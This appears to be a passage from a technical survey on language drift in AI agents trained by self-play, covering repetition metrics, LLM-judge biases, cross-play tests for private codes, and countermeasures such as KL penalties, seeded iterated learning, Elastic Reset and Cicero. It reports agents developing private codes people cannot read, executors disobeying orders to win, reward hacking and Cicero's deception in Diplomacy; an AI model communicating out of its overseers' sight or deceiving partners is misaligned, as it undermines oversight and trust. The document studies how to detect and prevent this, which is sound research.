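A bot that moves from "I need the hats" to "I don't need the hats" has made a concession, but a rule based on embedding distance could count the second message as repetition. Long messages can make this problem worse, because one word changes so little of the text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may not be available" in a long sentence about grants left a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the two versions. Changing it to "may very well be available", which barely alters the meaning, gave a lower similarity of 0.96.

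A similarity cutoff that works for one embedding model may fail for another. Cao found that most models gave unrelated sentences similarity scores between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family of models gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. Researchers can set a more meaningful cutoff by using the same embedding model to measure similarity in human conversations about the same task.

This baseline also helps because some similarity between turns is desirable. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026) uses word overlap and embedding similarity between consecutive turns as signs of continuity, but a loop could produce the same scores. In many transcripts, deciding whether similarity reflects continuity or a loop matters more than choosing how to measure it. For example, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) compared descriptions of the same picture in successive rounds and found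 that word overlap correlated strongly with ROUGE-L (0.89) and embedding similarity (0.82).

None of these measures reliably detects a repeated conversational move. A supporter might say "That sounds hard" about a job and "I can see why you're upset" about a divorce. Both replies acknowledge the person's feelings, though the words and topic differ. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) labelled such moves in 322 emotional-support conversations between people and chat models, and compared them with conversations between people. Consecutive turns from the models shared more words, but an embedding measure gave nearly identical scores for models and people (0.87 and 0.86). The labels revealed repeated moves that neither word overlap nor the embedding measure captured.

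### Repetition over longer stretches

A comparison between neighbouring turns misses cycles, such as the three-message conversation about Daniel. Pooling several turns can catch them. One common measure is

repeated share = 1 − (different four-word sequences / all four-word sequences).

Kim and colleagues calculated the share of repeated four-word sequences over stretches of 32 words, each of which contains 29 sequences. If a speaker keeps repeating the same six words, only six of the 29 are distinct, so the repeated share is 23/29, or about 0.79. However, the stretch has to be longer than the cycle, or no sequence will appear twice.

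The result also depends on the cutoff. In the 20 longest recorded conversations, Kim and colleagues counted 17 repetitive runs for the speech model Moshi with a cutoff of 0.2, 14 with 0.3 and 11 with 0.4. Requiring a problem to persist can also hide it. Their test for gibberish flagged BayLing-Duplex in 36 of 40 runs when one bad minute was enough, but in only 3 when it required three bad speaking minutes in a row. The model often fell silent after its first minute of gibberish, so there was no second bad minute to count.

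### One conversation and the others

The simplest measures of variety across conversations are vocabulary size and the share of distinct word sequences:

distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences.

Here n is usually one or two. The ratio falls as a collection of text grows, even if the model is as varied as before. By Heaps' law, distinct-1 is

V(n) / n = K × n^(β − 1).

If vocabulary size grows as text length to the power β, with β = 0.6, a text ten times as long has only about 40% of the original ratio of distinct words to total words. Vocabulary size itself rises with length. A fair comparison therefore uses samples with the same number of words, drawn from the same kinds of game.

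Counting repeated word sequences can miss messages that propose the same plan in different words. For example, these three invented openings share few word sequences but propose the same split: "I'd like the books, and you can have the rest", "Could you leave me the books and keep everything else?" and "Books for me, remainder for you".

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this weakness by having crowd workers write sets of responses in varied wording, some with many different ideas and some with few. Measures based on word sequences gave near-maximal scores to both kinds of set. Embedding measures distinguished them better, but not as well as human raters did. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) likewise found that measures based on content were consistently more accurate than those based on word sequences.

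A program can apply an embedding measure to whole conversations by averaging the distance between every pair. This takes more computation than counting words, since 500 conversations make 124,750 pairs. The measure also handles negation poorly, so two negotiations that end in opposite deals may score as similar.

### The CORE score

Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, combined several of these measures into a single score for conversations between models:

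CORE = (H / log K) × (1 − R)^α × (1 − S)^β.

H is the entropy of the conversation's "modes" (clusters of similar behaviour or themes), and K is the maximum number of modes. R is the share of word sequences that occur more than once, and S is the average cosine similarity between consecutive messages. The powers α and β are the Zipf and Heaps exponents of the generated dialogues. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more varied dialogue.

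For example, if H / log K is 0.8, R is 0.3, S is 0.5, α is 1.9 and β is 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.51 × 0.66, or about 0.27. If R rises to 0.6, the score drops to about 0.09. Because the three parts are multiplied, the score is close to zero whenever any one of them is.

The researchers used eight open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They paired every model with itself and with each of the others, in both speaking orders, making 64 pairs. Each pair had 30 ten-turn conversations in each of three settings, for a total of 5,760. The researchers opened each conversation with a prompt to solve a puzzle together (cooperative), outwit an opponent in a negotiation (competitive), or chat about anything (neutral).

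These settings were only loosely games. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the prompts supplied no puzzle, objects or points. In one cooperative conversation, the models made up a grid with a hidden message and congratulated each other on decoding it. The results therefore show how models talk when told to cooperate or compete, which may differ from how they talk when a reward depends on it.

| Setting | CORE | Zipf exponent | Heaps exponent | Different words |
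|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.163 | 2.03 | 0.604 | 1,059 |
| Competitive | 0.155 | 1.97 | 0.600 | 1,163 |
| Neutral | 0.247 | 1.90 | 0.637 | 1,699 |

Casual chat was the most varied, with the highest score and the largest vocabulary. Its Zipf and Heaps exponents differed significantly from those of both other settings. A stated goal seems to narrow the language, whether the goal is shared or not.

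The contrast between cooperation and competition is much weaker. Pandey and colleagues conclude that cooperation brings more repetition and faster vocabulary growth than competition. The Zipf exponents support part of this, since cooperative models relied more heavily on their most common words (p = 0.04). But the difference in Heaps exponents could easily be chance (p = 0.84), and cooperative conversations had the smallest vocabulary. The paper also reports that competitive dialogues had a high rate of repeated words when counted directly, which fits poorly with its conclusion. The two CORE averages differ by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

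Self-play made little difference to the score. The eight models' conversations with their own copies averaged 0.16 for cooperation, 0.16 for competition and 0.25 for neutral chat, almost the same as for all 64 pairs. Vocabulary was 6–10% smaller in self-play. Chat training affected the score more. Llama, Mistral and Gemma each appeared in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. In self-play, the instruction-trained versions scored higher in every setting, with scores between 0.06 and 0.45, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for the base versions.

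CORE catches obvious loops. A negotiation scored 0.004 when two models alternated between "I know you don't want to pay a lot of money" and "I know you want to make a lot of money", adding each time that they had a great deal. But the highest-scoring sample conversation that Pandey and colleagues published, at 0.87, contains what most people would consider a breakdown. It begins as a pleasant chat about books. After the speakers say goodbye, one of them suddenly asks for a short story about time travel, and both start writing it. The abrupt change probably helped the score because it adds new words and a new theme.

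The formula has no term for human usage, so random words could score well by being varied and dissimilar from turn to turn. Oddly, it also gives a lower score to a conversation whose vocabulary grows faster, if everything else is equal. Faster growth means a higher β, which raises 1 − S to a higher power, and this makes it smaller because 1 − S normally lies between 0 and 1. The paper illustrates CORE with sample dialogues but doesn't test it against human ratings, so the score is best read alongside the separate measures it combines.

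### Why a loop can look fluent

Perplexity misses loops because of the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, which also affects a reference model that reads the transcript so far.

The effect on an average is large. Suppose a message of ten different words has a perplexity of 50 when it first appears, and that the reference model then gives every word of each repetition a probability of 0.99. The perplexity of ten copies in a row is

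exp((ln 50 + 9 × 0.01) / 10) ≈ 1.5.

By this measure, the text seems to have become far more fluent.

Wang, Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added meaningless repetition to the Wikipedia passages. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 36 when they repeated the last ten tokens once, and to 4.8 when they repeated them 12 times. Repeating only the last token once raised perplexity in 70% of passages, but nine repetitions raised it in fewer than 1%. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same problem in models other than GPT-2. Ten repetitions of a sentence made it much more likely under every large model tested.

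Scoring each message without its history prevents earlier turns from lowering its perplexity, but it doesn't help when the message itself loops. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping text even when the text is scored on its own.

A perplexity cutoff can also miss gibberish. One of the speech models tested by Kim and colleagues produced a minute of speech that included "of many of of of of a of four". Three reference models gave it a perplexity between 3 and 4, while an ordinary greeting scored between 35 and 86. Across 2,750 minutes of speech, no perplexity cutoff separated gibberish from readable text.

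The entropy of the speaking model's next-token distribution worked better. It stayed near zero during readable speech and was usually far higher during gibberish. Measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It may also miss a stable loop, because entropy is low when the next repetition is predictable.

A more practical safeguard is to combine perplexity with a measure of repetition. *RangeSWA* (2026) advises reading it together with word entropy and the share of repeated four-word sequences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) puts two measures into one formula:

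(distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity).

The ten-word message above scores 1/3.91, or about 0.26, when it appears once. Ten copies contain only 10 different word pairs out of 99, so they score about 0.03 even though their perplexity is much lower. A single formula is convenient, but separate numbers make it easier to tell whether a low score comes from repetition or strange English.

### Models as references and judges

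A reference model can share the habits it is used to detect. If researchers use the starting model as the reference, odd phrases that model already used often will not count as drift. A reference model from another company may help, but it could have learned from similar text.

Low perplexity doesn't show that text is more human, either. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three recent chat models rewrite personal stories and scored both versions with GPT-2, a much older model. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If two bots moved toward this smoother style during self-play, the drop in perplexity would look like an improvement, even though their messages were becoming less like human writing.

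Researchers often ask a language model to judge text instead, since it can follow meaning in a way that counts and distances can't. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* compared methods on 160 human-labelled answers about US regulations. A model judge distinguished well-supported answers from unsupported or contradicted ones with 98.6% balanced accuracy on the 84% of cases it decided. Ranking the answers by cosine distance gave a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

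Model judges are less reliable when asked which text is better written. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models rated text with low perplexity higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A judge with this bias could favour the predictable style that copies of a model fall into. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges preferred machine summaries to human ones, especially when the two shared few words. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, although the human comparison used only two people and 30 pairs.

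Some of the apparent bias comes from judges' uncertainty about difficult questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge had answered a question badly and then preferred its own answer to a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much the preference changed. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of what earlier studies had measured as self-preference.

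This result weakens the claim that judges favour their own writing in particular. It doesn't rule out a preference for machine style, because the replacement answers also came from models. A judge that favours that style in general will favour both answers, so the comparison won't reveal the bias.

### Readers and partners from outside

Text statistics can't show whether anyone outside a trained pair understands the messages. Researchers tested this with human listeners in the picture game, and Sullivan and Koller tested reasoning text with models that had not written it. In a conversation, researchers can go further by replacing one of the speakers.

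The two-button game shows what we can learn by replacing the listener. Suppose one speaker still follows English and another has learned the swapped code, in which "push red" means the blue button. The table shows how often each speaker would succeed with different listeners if every listener followed its own code perfectly.

| Listener | English speaker | Speaker with swapped code |
|---|---|---|
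| The one it trained with | 100% | 100% |
| From a run that kept English | 100% | 0% |
| From a run that also swapped the words | 0% | 100% |
| Frozen model from before training | 100% | 0% |
| Person | 100% | 0% |

Pairing agents from different training runs can reveal a private code without human labour. One useful measure is the average success of pairs that trained together minus the average success of pairs from different runs. A large gap means the runs developed different conventions, but it doesn't show which of them moved away from English. A small gap is reassuring only if the runs had a chance to diverge, since runs that share a starting model, data and reward may all pick up the same habit.

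To estimate when the language changed, researchers could save the listener after every round and give each saved version the newest speaker's messages. If listeners from round four onward respond correctly and earlier ones don't, the convention probably arose around round four. This test can't detect habits from before training. An early listener may also fail because it plays badly, so it should receive clear human messages as well. If it fails on those too, the new speaker's language isn't necessarily the problem.

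Human evaluation is the only direct test of whether the messages work for people, and it may also reveal problems that automatic checks miss. Kim and colleagues had eight listeners rate 40 one-minute clips, then compared the majority ratings with those of a Gemini model that had read the transcripts. The two agreed on 36 clips. In the other four, most listeners heard gibberish that Gemini had not flagged.

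But people also judge writing differently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred writing by human experts, while the others rated the AI's writing quality higher. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. A question with a checkable answer, such as which items the speaker wants, avoids much of this disagreement.

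The result also depends on whether the outsider can reply. A reader who sees only a finished transcript can't ask what a phrase means, so the test may exaggerate the problem. A partner who can ask questions may clear up misunderstandings, so that they don't show in the final score. Counting requests for clarification alongside success would show how much work the partner had to do.

Pairing a model with an outside partner is a poor test for loops. Maiti and colleagues connected two models from different companies, and most of the models' conversations still ended in repetition. A new partner that reads a repetitive history can fall into the same loop, so detecting loops still requires comparing turns with earlier ones.

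| Failure | Measure | Known miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structural drift | Perplexity under a reference model | Repetitive gibberish that is easy to predict |
| Semantic drift | Probability of the message given what it describes | A few changed words hidden in an average |
| Pragmatic drift | Success with people or with partners from other runs | A code that the other runs also learned, or misunderstandings that a partner repairs |
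| Repeated wording | Word-set overlap, longest common subsequence or BLEU between turns | The same demand in new words |
| Empty paraphrase | Embedding distance between turns | The same conversational move on a new topic |
| Loop | Share of repeated four-word sequences | A cycle longer than the stretch of text, or a loop of paraphrases |
| Overuse of common words | Zipf and Heaps exponents | Scrambled word order and swapped meanings |
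| Loss of variety | Distinct word sequences and vocabulary size | The same plan in different words |

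## Keeping language close to human usage during training

Several training methods aim to prevent language drift. Some reward good English, some penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, and some regularly move the model's weights back toward an earlier state. Others train a model on several tasks or with several partners, or avoid using the game's reward to train the model that writes the messages. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models much smaller than today's chat models.

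### Rewards for fluency and accuracy

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a translation game that let them measure drift directly. A speaker translates a French sentence into English, and a listener translates that English into German. The sentences are captions for 30,000 photographs, and each caption exists in all three languages. The researchers trained the pair with only the French and German captions, and used the English ones to check the speaker's translations.

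Both players were small recurrent networks that had already learned to translate from TED talks. During the game, the listener learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The speaker learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = log p(correct German | English message),

where p is the listener's probability. The English affects this reward only through its usefulness to a listener that is adapting at the same time. Nothing rewarded the speaker for stopping, so its messages became very long, and the researchers limited each one to the length of the French sentence.

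The BLEU score for German, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One message about an old man in a black jacket ended in "table table table table table table" and left out the word "man", yet the listener wrote "Mann" in German. In one run, the speaker used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have mentioned a child, although no training text connected the two words.

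Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the speaker's reward. The first, β₁ log p(message) under a language model trained on English text, measures fluency. The second is β₂ log p(image | message) under a model that matches captions to photographs. If a message describes the wrong thing, the correct photograph becomes less likely and the reward falls. Both models stayed fixed during the game.

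| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both players, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With a language model of Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With the Wikipedia model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With a language model of image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With the caption model and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

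The language-model reward restored much of the grammar but did not measure whether a message was accurate. The paper gives the example "democracy is a political system", which is perfect English but doesn't describe two elephants and a lion. The reward also favoured common words and led the speaker to fill messages with quotation marks, which are frequent in many text collections but rare in captions. On the TED talks, the speaker reproduced 32% of the adjectives in the human translations after training on the task alone, 21% with the language-model reward added, and 33% with images added as well. In the caption about the old man, the version trained with images kept the colour of the jacket, which the language-model version had lost.

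Images alone barely improved the English score, perhaps because a few correct keywords, in any order, can identify a photograph. Replacing Wikipedia with captions as the text for the language model improved the score by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for adding images to the Wikipedia version.

The image reward needs a picture for every training example, and negotiations don't come with pictures. A model that checks messages against the objects in the pool could provide a similar reward. Neither reward directly prevents pragmatic drift, which can occur in fluent, true sentences.

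### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which is closely related to the language-model reward. As *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* points out, the penalty has two parts:

−KL(model‖reference) = H(model) + average log p(message) under the reference.

The last term is the language-model reward. On its own, it is highest when the model always writes the most probable text. The entropy term H rewards variety, so the sum of the two terms is highest when the model matches the reference distribution.

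In practice, a program takes a message y that the model wrote in context x and subtracts

β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

from its reward. If the model gives the message ten times the probability that the reference gives it, and β is 0.1, the message loses 0.23 points.

The weight β determines how much extra reward can justify an unusual message. With unlimited training, the best distribution under this penalty is

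π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the task reward. Suppose a coded message earns 0.1 points more than a plain English one, but the reference considers it a million times less likely. If these are the only two options, the model will use the code this often:

| β | Factor in favour of the code | Share of messages in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 2% |
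| 0.005 | about 485 million | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 takes the code from rare to nearly universal. A value that keeps the code rare in one game may therefore fail in another where using the code earns slightly more reward.

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using values of β from 0 to 1. Larger values gave less drift for the same reward but slowed training.

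The penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing private codes in good English. Suppose the reference model gives five true captions equal probability and the speaker always sends the one its code requires. The penalty is then β × ln 5, or only 0.016 points if β is 0.01. In the picture game, the messages of the speaker that lost its grammar had an average log probability of −442. A speaker that always sent one message with that log probability would lose about 4.4 points. This may be why a KL penalty restored the grammar in that game but people still understood the speaker less well than one that had never played.

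The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model's input. In the translation game, researchers used a model of English that had no access to the French sentence. Its probabilities can reflect whether "a punk is sitting on a rock" is plausible English, but not whether it is a good translation. A frozen copy of the starting model receives the same prompt as the model being trained, so it can give "punk" a low probability because the French word is "enfant". The penalty therefore also discourages some semantic drift.

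This difference may help explain the weak results in translation. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, both the English and the German were worse with a KL penalty than without one. The paper attributes this to the entropy term, because removing it improved both scores. Noukhovitch and colleagues found a small benefit, as English BLEU rose from 29.6 to 30.8 and German stayed at 33.2.

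### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning adapts an idea from research on how human languages evolve. In that research, each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before. Regular patterns are easier to learn from few examples than arbitrary exceptions, so they are more likely to survive. The method is "seeded" because it starts from a model that already knows a human language. It works as follows:

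1. Copy the current speaker and listener. The copies become the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together on the task.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each of many situations, always choosing the most likely word.
4. Train the student speaker briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Train the student listener on the task while the student speaker stays fixed.
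6. Return to step 1 with the updated students.

In the translation game, steps 2, 4 and 5 took 4,000, 200 and 300 updates, respectively. The student speaker never receives the task reward directly, and it trains too briefly to copy everything its teacher does. The researchers expected the student to pick up the teacher's useful habits and miss the irregular ones. Their measurements support this: a language model usually assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

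The lengths of the phases need tuning. In a simpler game, teachers trained briefly gave the students little to learn from, and those trained for a long time had already drifted. When each student restarted from the original model, the task score stopped improving early.

The table compares this method with adding an imitation loss on human text, weighted by α, to the task loss.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
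|---|---|---|
| None | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Listener only | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Both players, task only | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Task and human text, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Task and human text, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
| Task and human text, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its original level without more human text. But it filters out drift only while it runs, because it holds nothing permanently fixed. When the researchers switched to ordinary task training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score soon fell sharply.

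The method also didn't prevent all garbled output. The trained speaker translated a caption about a man climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a test with 22 people, raters preferred its English to the original speaker's in 60% of comparisons when they could see the French, but in only 41% when they couldn't. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The translations may have become more accurate and slightly less fluent, which a single BLEU score can't show.

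Lu and colleagues ran the training for longer and found weaknesses in both methods. When the loss included human text, the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its speaker became worse at predicting human translations.

They suggested that a conflict between the two losses caused the collapse. At first, the cosine between the losses' gradients was about zero, so the gradients were unrelated. It became negative just as the English collapsed, which means that improving one loss tended to worsen the other. The human text came from TED talks and the task used image captions, so the two may have required different English. A larger α delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

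The proposed solution, supervised seeded iterated learning, adds the human text only when training the teachers. The students still learn by imitating their teachers, so they are never trained on two conflicting losses at once. This version avoided the collapse and had the highest final English score, with German about as good as before. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, though not as well as a model trained with human text throughout. Mixing human text into the students' examples instead was unstable and needed careful tuning.

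Later results cast doubt on how widely seeded iterated learning works. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the translation game with transformers and could not get the method to beat task training alone, even after extensive tuning and correspondence with its inventors. It scored 27.3 for English and 28.2 for German, while task training scored 29.6 and 33.2. They also estimated the speaker's gradient differently, so the architecture may not be the only reason the method did worse.

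### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed a simpler way to pull a model back. Elastic Reset keeps a running average of the model's weights. If θ stands for the current weights, θ̄ for the average and θ₀ for the original weights, each training step updates the average by

θ̄ ← (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄.

After a fixed number of steps, the program sets the current weights to the average (θ ← θ̄), then sets the average to the original weights (θ̄ ← θ₀), and continues training. Only the original weights stay fixed throughout.

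| Training with transformers | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Listener only | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Both players, task only | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| With human text | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 36.3 | 32.9 |

Elastic Reset kept the English as good as that of a speaker never trained on the game, and lost only 0.3 points on German. The first reset caused a small drop in German, which recovered within 5,000 steps. It also improved the English by a large amount, and most of that improvement lasted. These runs also used a very small KL penalty.

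The published settings don't fully explain this. The paper reports an η of 0.99 and a reset every 23,000 steps. By the formula above, the original weights make up only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of the average after 1,000 steps. By the time of a reset, the average should therefore consist almost entirely of recent weights, so it is unclear why using it would bring back so much English. Averaging may remove noise from recent updates, or the code may have updated the average less often than the paper describes.

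The researchers also tested Elastic Reset on models that wrote single replies. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to answer technical questions, using a reward learned from votes on a question-and-answer site. Standard training with a KL penalty raised the reward by 0.81 but reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first try from 11.0% to 7.8%. Elastic Reset raised the reward by 0.96 and kept the share at 11.0%. This suggests that the method protects general abilities, but the model had no partner, so the test can't show whether the method prevents private codes.

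Elastic Reset adds little computation, and the program can store the average outside the graphics card's memory. The main difficulty is choosing when to reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. A run that ends just after a reset may lose some reward.

### More tasks and more partners

Two players can sustain a private code most easily when they use it for only one purpose. Jacob and colleagues showed how a second task can prevent such a code in the two-button game, where the speaker follows English with probability p and the listener with probability q. Starting from p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, joint training led to the swapped code.

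Now suppose the same listener also plays with a second speaker in a game where each picture requires the other button. Both speakers start with the same habits. A habit that produces the right English message 30% of the time in one game produces it 70% of the time in the other. The pull on the listener is

(2 × 0.3 − 1) + (2 × 0.7 − 1) = −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.

The listener therefore stays at q = 0.6 at first. Each speaker has a gradient of 2q − 1 = +0.2, so both move toward English. The listener's total gradient then becomes positive, and it follows English more closely too. Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the listener starts above one half and both speakers start alike.

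The proof depends on the pulls from the two games cancelling. If the speakers were equally bad at English in both games (p = 0.3), the pulls would instead add up to −0.8. Adding tasks helps when they require the same words in different ways, but repeating one task with new pictures may do little.

The researchers also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor sends orders such as "attack with dragon" and an executor controls the army. Both began by imitating human players and then learned from winning and losing. Some executors trained on one version of the game, and others on three versions in which different units were strong, with a separate instructor for each version. The table shows how often the executors won the original version.

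| Executor's training | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with an instructor that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions, three times as many games each | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those executors played the same total number of games. The win rate of the one trained on a single version was about 10 percentage points higher with its own instructor but slightly lower with the instructor that imitated people, so its advantage seems to have depended on its partner. The instructor that imitated people also chose worse strategies, so drift doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns.

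Some words changed meaning more than others. Executors often built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger and the mistake helped them win. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, came to 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. Training on more versions reduced semantic drift but did not eliminate it.

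Training with many partners works in a similar way. In the two-button game, a speaker that plays with several listeners follows their average. If four listeners have q = 0.9 and one has q = 0.2, the average is 0.76 and the speaker still moves toward English. If it played only with the last listener, it would move away from English. But listeners that learn alongside the speaker can all adopt the same new code, so adding partners is more useful if some of them learned separately or stay fixed. More partners also require more computation, since each has to play and perhaps train.

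### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they exchange private messages, then all move at once. Players need allies but don't have to keep their promises.

Self-play alone had produced poor partners even in a version without messages. An earlier program, DORA, learned from scratch and became superhuman in a two-player version, but did badly against humanlike players in the full game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore gave each player the objective

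expected score − λ × KL(policy‖human imitation),

where the imitation model predicts what people would do. This is a KL penalty on moves instead of words. With a large λ, the program plays like a person, and with a small λ it mostly maximises its score.

During planning, the researchers used different values of λ to keep the predicted moves of other players fairly close to human habits and to give the program's own moves more freedom. The program therefore searched for moves that worked well against people rather than against copies of itself. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, ranked first and third.

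*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that plays the game and converses with the other players. Its planner learned from self-play, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Its separate language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, learned to imitate 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games and was never trained on the game's reward.

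The planner influenced messages through "intents", which are planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. The researchers used another model to label each human message with the moves it implied, so the language model learned which words go with which plans. During a game, the process had four steps:

1. Predict what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
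2. Choose good moves for Cicero, and moves for its partner that are plausible and also help Cicero.
3. Write several candidate messages that fit those moves.
4. Remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

This addresses all three kinds of drift to some extent. The game's reward can't damage the grammar, and the intents and filters help keep messages accurate. The planner trained through self-play without messages, so copies of Cicero couldn't develop a private code in words.

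In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once. Its language was weaker than its play. Human raters found 93% of a sample of its unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that wasn't given the board or the intents. They considered only 37% of Cicero's messages in the sample high quality. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) shows one conversation in which the program contradicts its own earlier request to Italy.

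Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later had Cicero play about two dozen more games with people. Cicero consistently played better than the humans, but mainly because of its strategy; it had difficulty with deception and persuasion. This is a drawback of separating the language from the reward, because playing the game can then improve what the program proposes but not how it phrases it. The method also needs a large collection of human conversations about the same task, which few tasks have.

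### Does limiting drift cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller proved that any limit on drift also limits the best possible reward. Yet in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every added constraint improved both the German and the English. The best combination of constraints for German scored 28.08, compared with 24.51 for the unconstrained pair.

These results don't conflict. The theorem is about the best possible models with and without a constraint. Any model allowed under the constraint is also allowed without it, so removing the constraint can't make the best possible model worse. But training has limited time and data, so it may not find that model, and a constraint can help it find a good one sooner.

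Suppose unconstrained training approaches a maximum score of 1.00, and constrained training approaches only 0.95 but learns twice as fast:

unconstrained score = 1 − e^(−0.1t), constrained score = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−0.2t)).

| Training time t | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

An experiment that stopped at 20 would show the constraint improving the score, but continuing to 50 would reveal a drawback.

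Constraining the speaker to stay close to English could speed up learning in the translation game for two reasons. The listener already understands English, and some of that knowledge becomes useless whenever the speaker changes its language. The constraint also narrows the search. A vocabulary of about 20,000 word pieces allows roughly 10⁴³ messages of ten pieces, and very few of them are sensible English.

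Constraints can also help a model handle new situations. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* tested this in a small game about objects with five properties. After training on only 30 objects, all the methods it compared scored perfectly on them, so the constraint couldn't have raised the training reward. But seeded iterated learning did best on about 3,100 unseen objects. The translation scores also come from new sentences. They measure BLEU, whereas the training maximised the probability of the correct German, so they don't directly test a theorem about the maximum reward.

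Strict constraints lowered translation scores in these experiments. Raising the weight on human text from 1 to 5 lowered German BLEU from 27.35 to 24.64, and keeping the speaker fixed lowered it further, to 22.02. In the later experiment with transformers, no constrained method beat the unconstrained pair's German score of 33.2, though a KL penalty matched it. The unconstrained transformer pair may have been closer to its maximum score, leaving less room for a constraint to help, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

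A single final score can therefore be misleading. Noukhovitch and colleagues recommend saving the model at many points during training and plotting task reward against drift. If one method has less drift at every level of reward, it is better no matter when the researchers stop training. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much drift the researchers can accept.

### What recent training uses

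The KL penalty is still the standard method for models trained on human preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most common way to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. Another established approach, which OpenAI used in 2022, adds a loss for imitating ordinary text, much as the translation game used human text.

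The same paper proposes penalising the size of the gradient instead. This steers training toward weights where small changes have little effect on the reward. In experiments on human preferences and maths problems, the gradient penalty worked better than using a KL penalty or removing it. Those experiments trained models to answer prompts, not to talk to each other.

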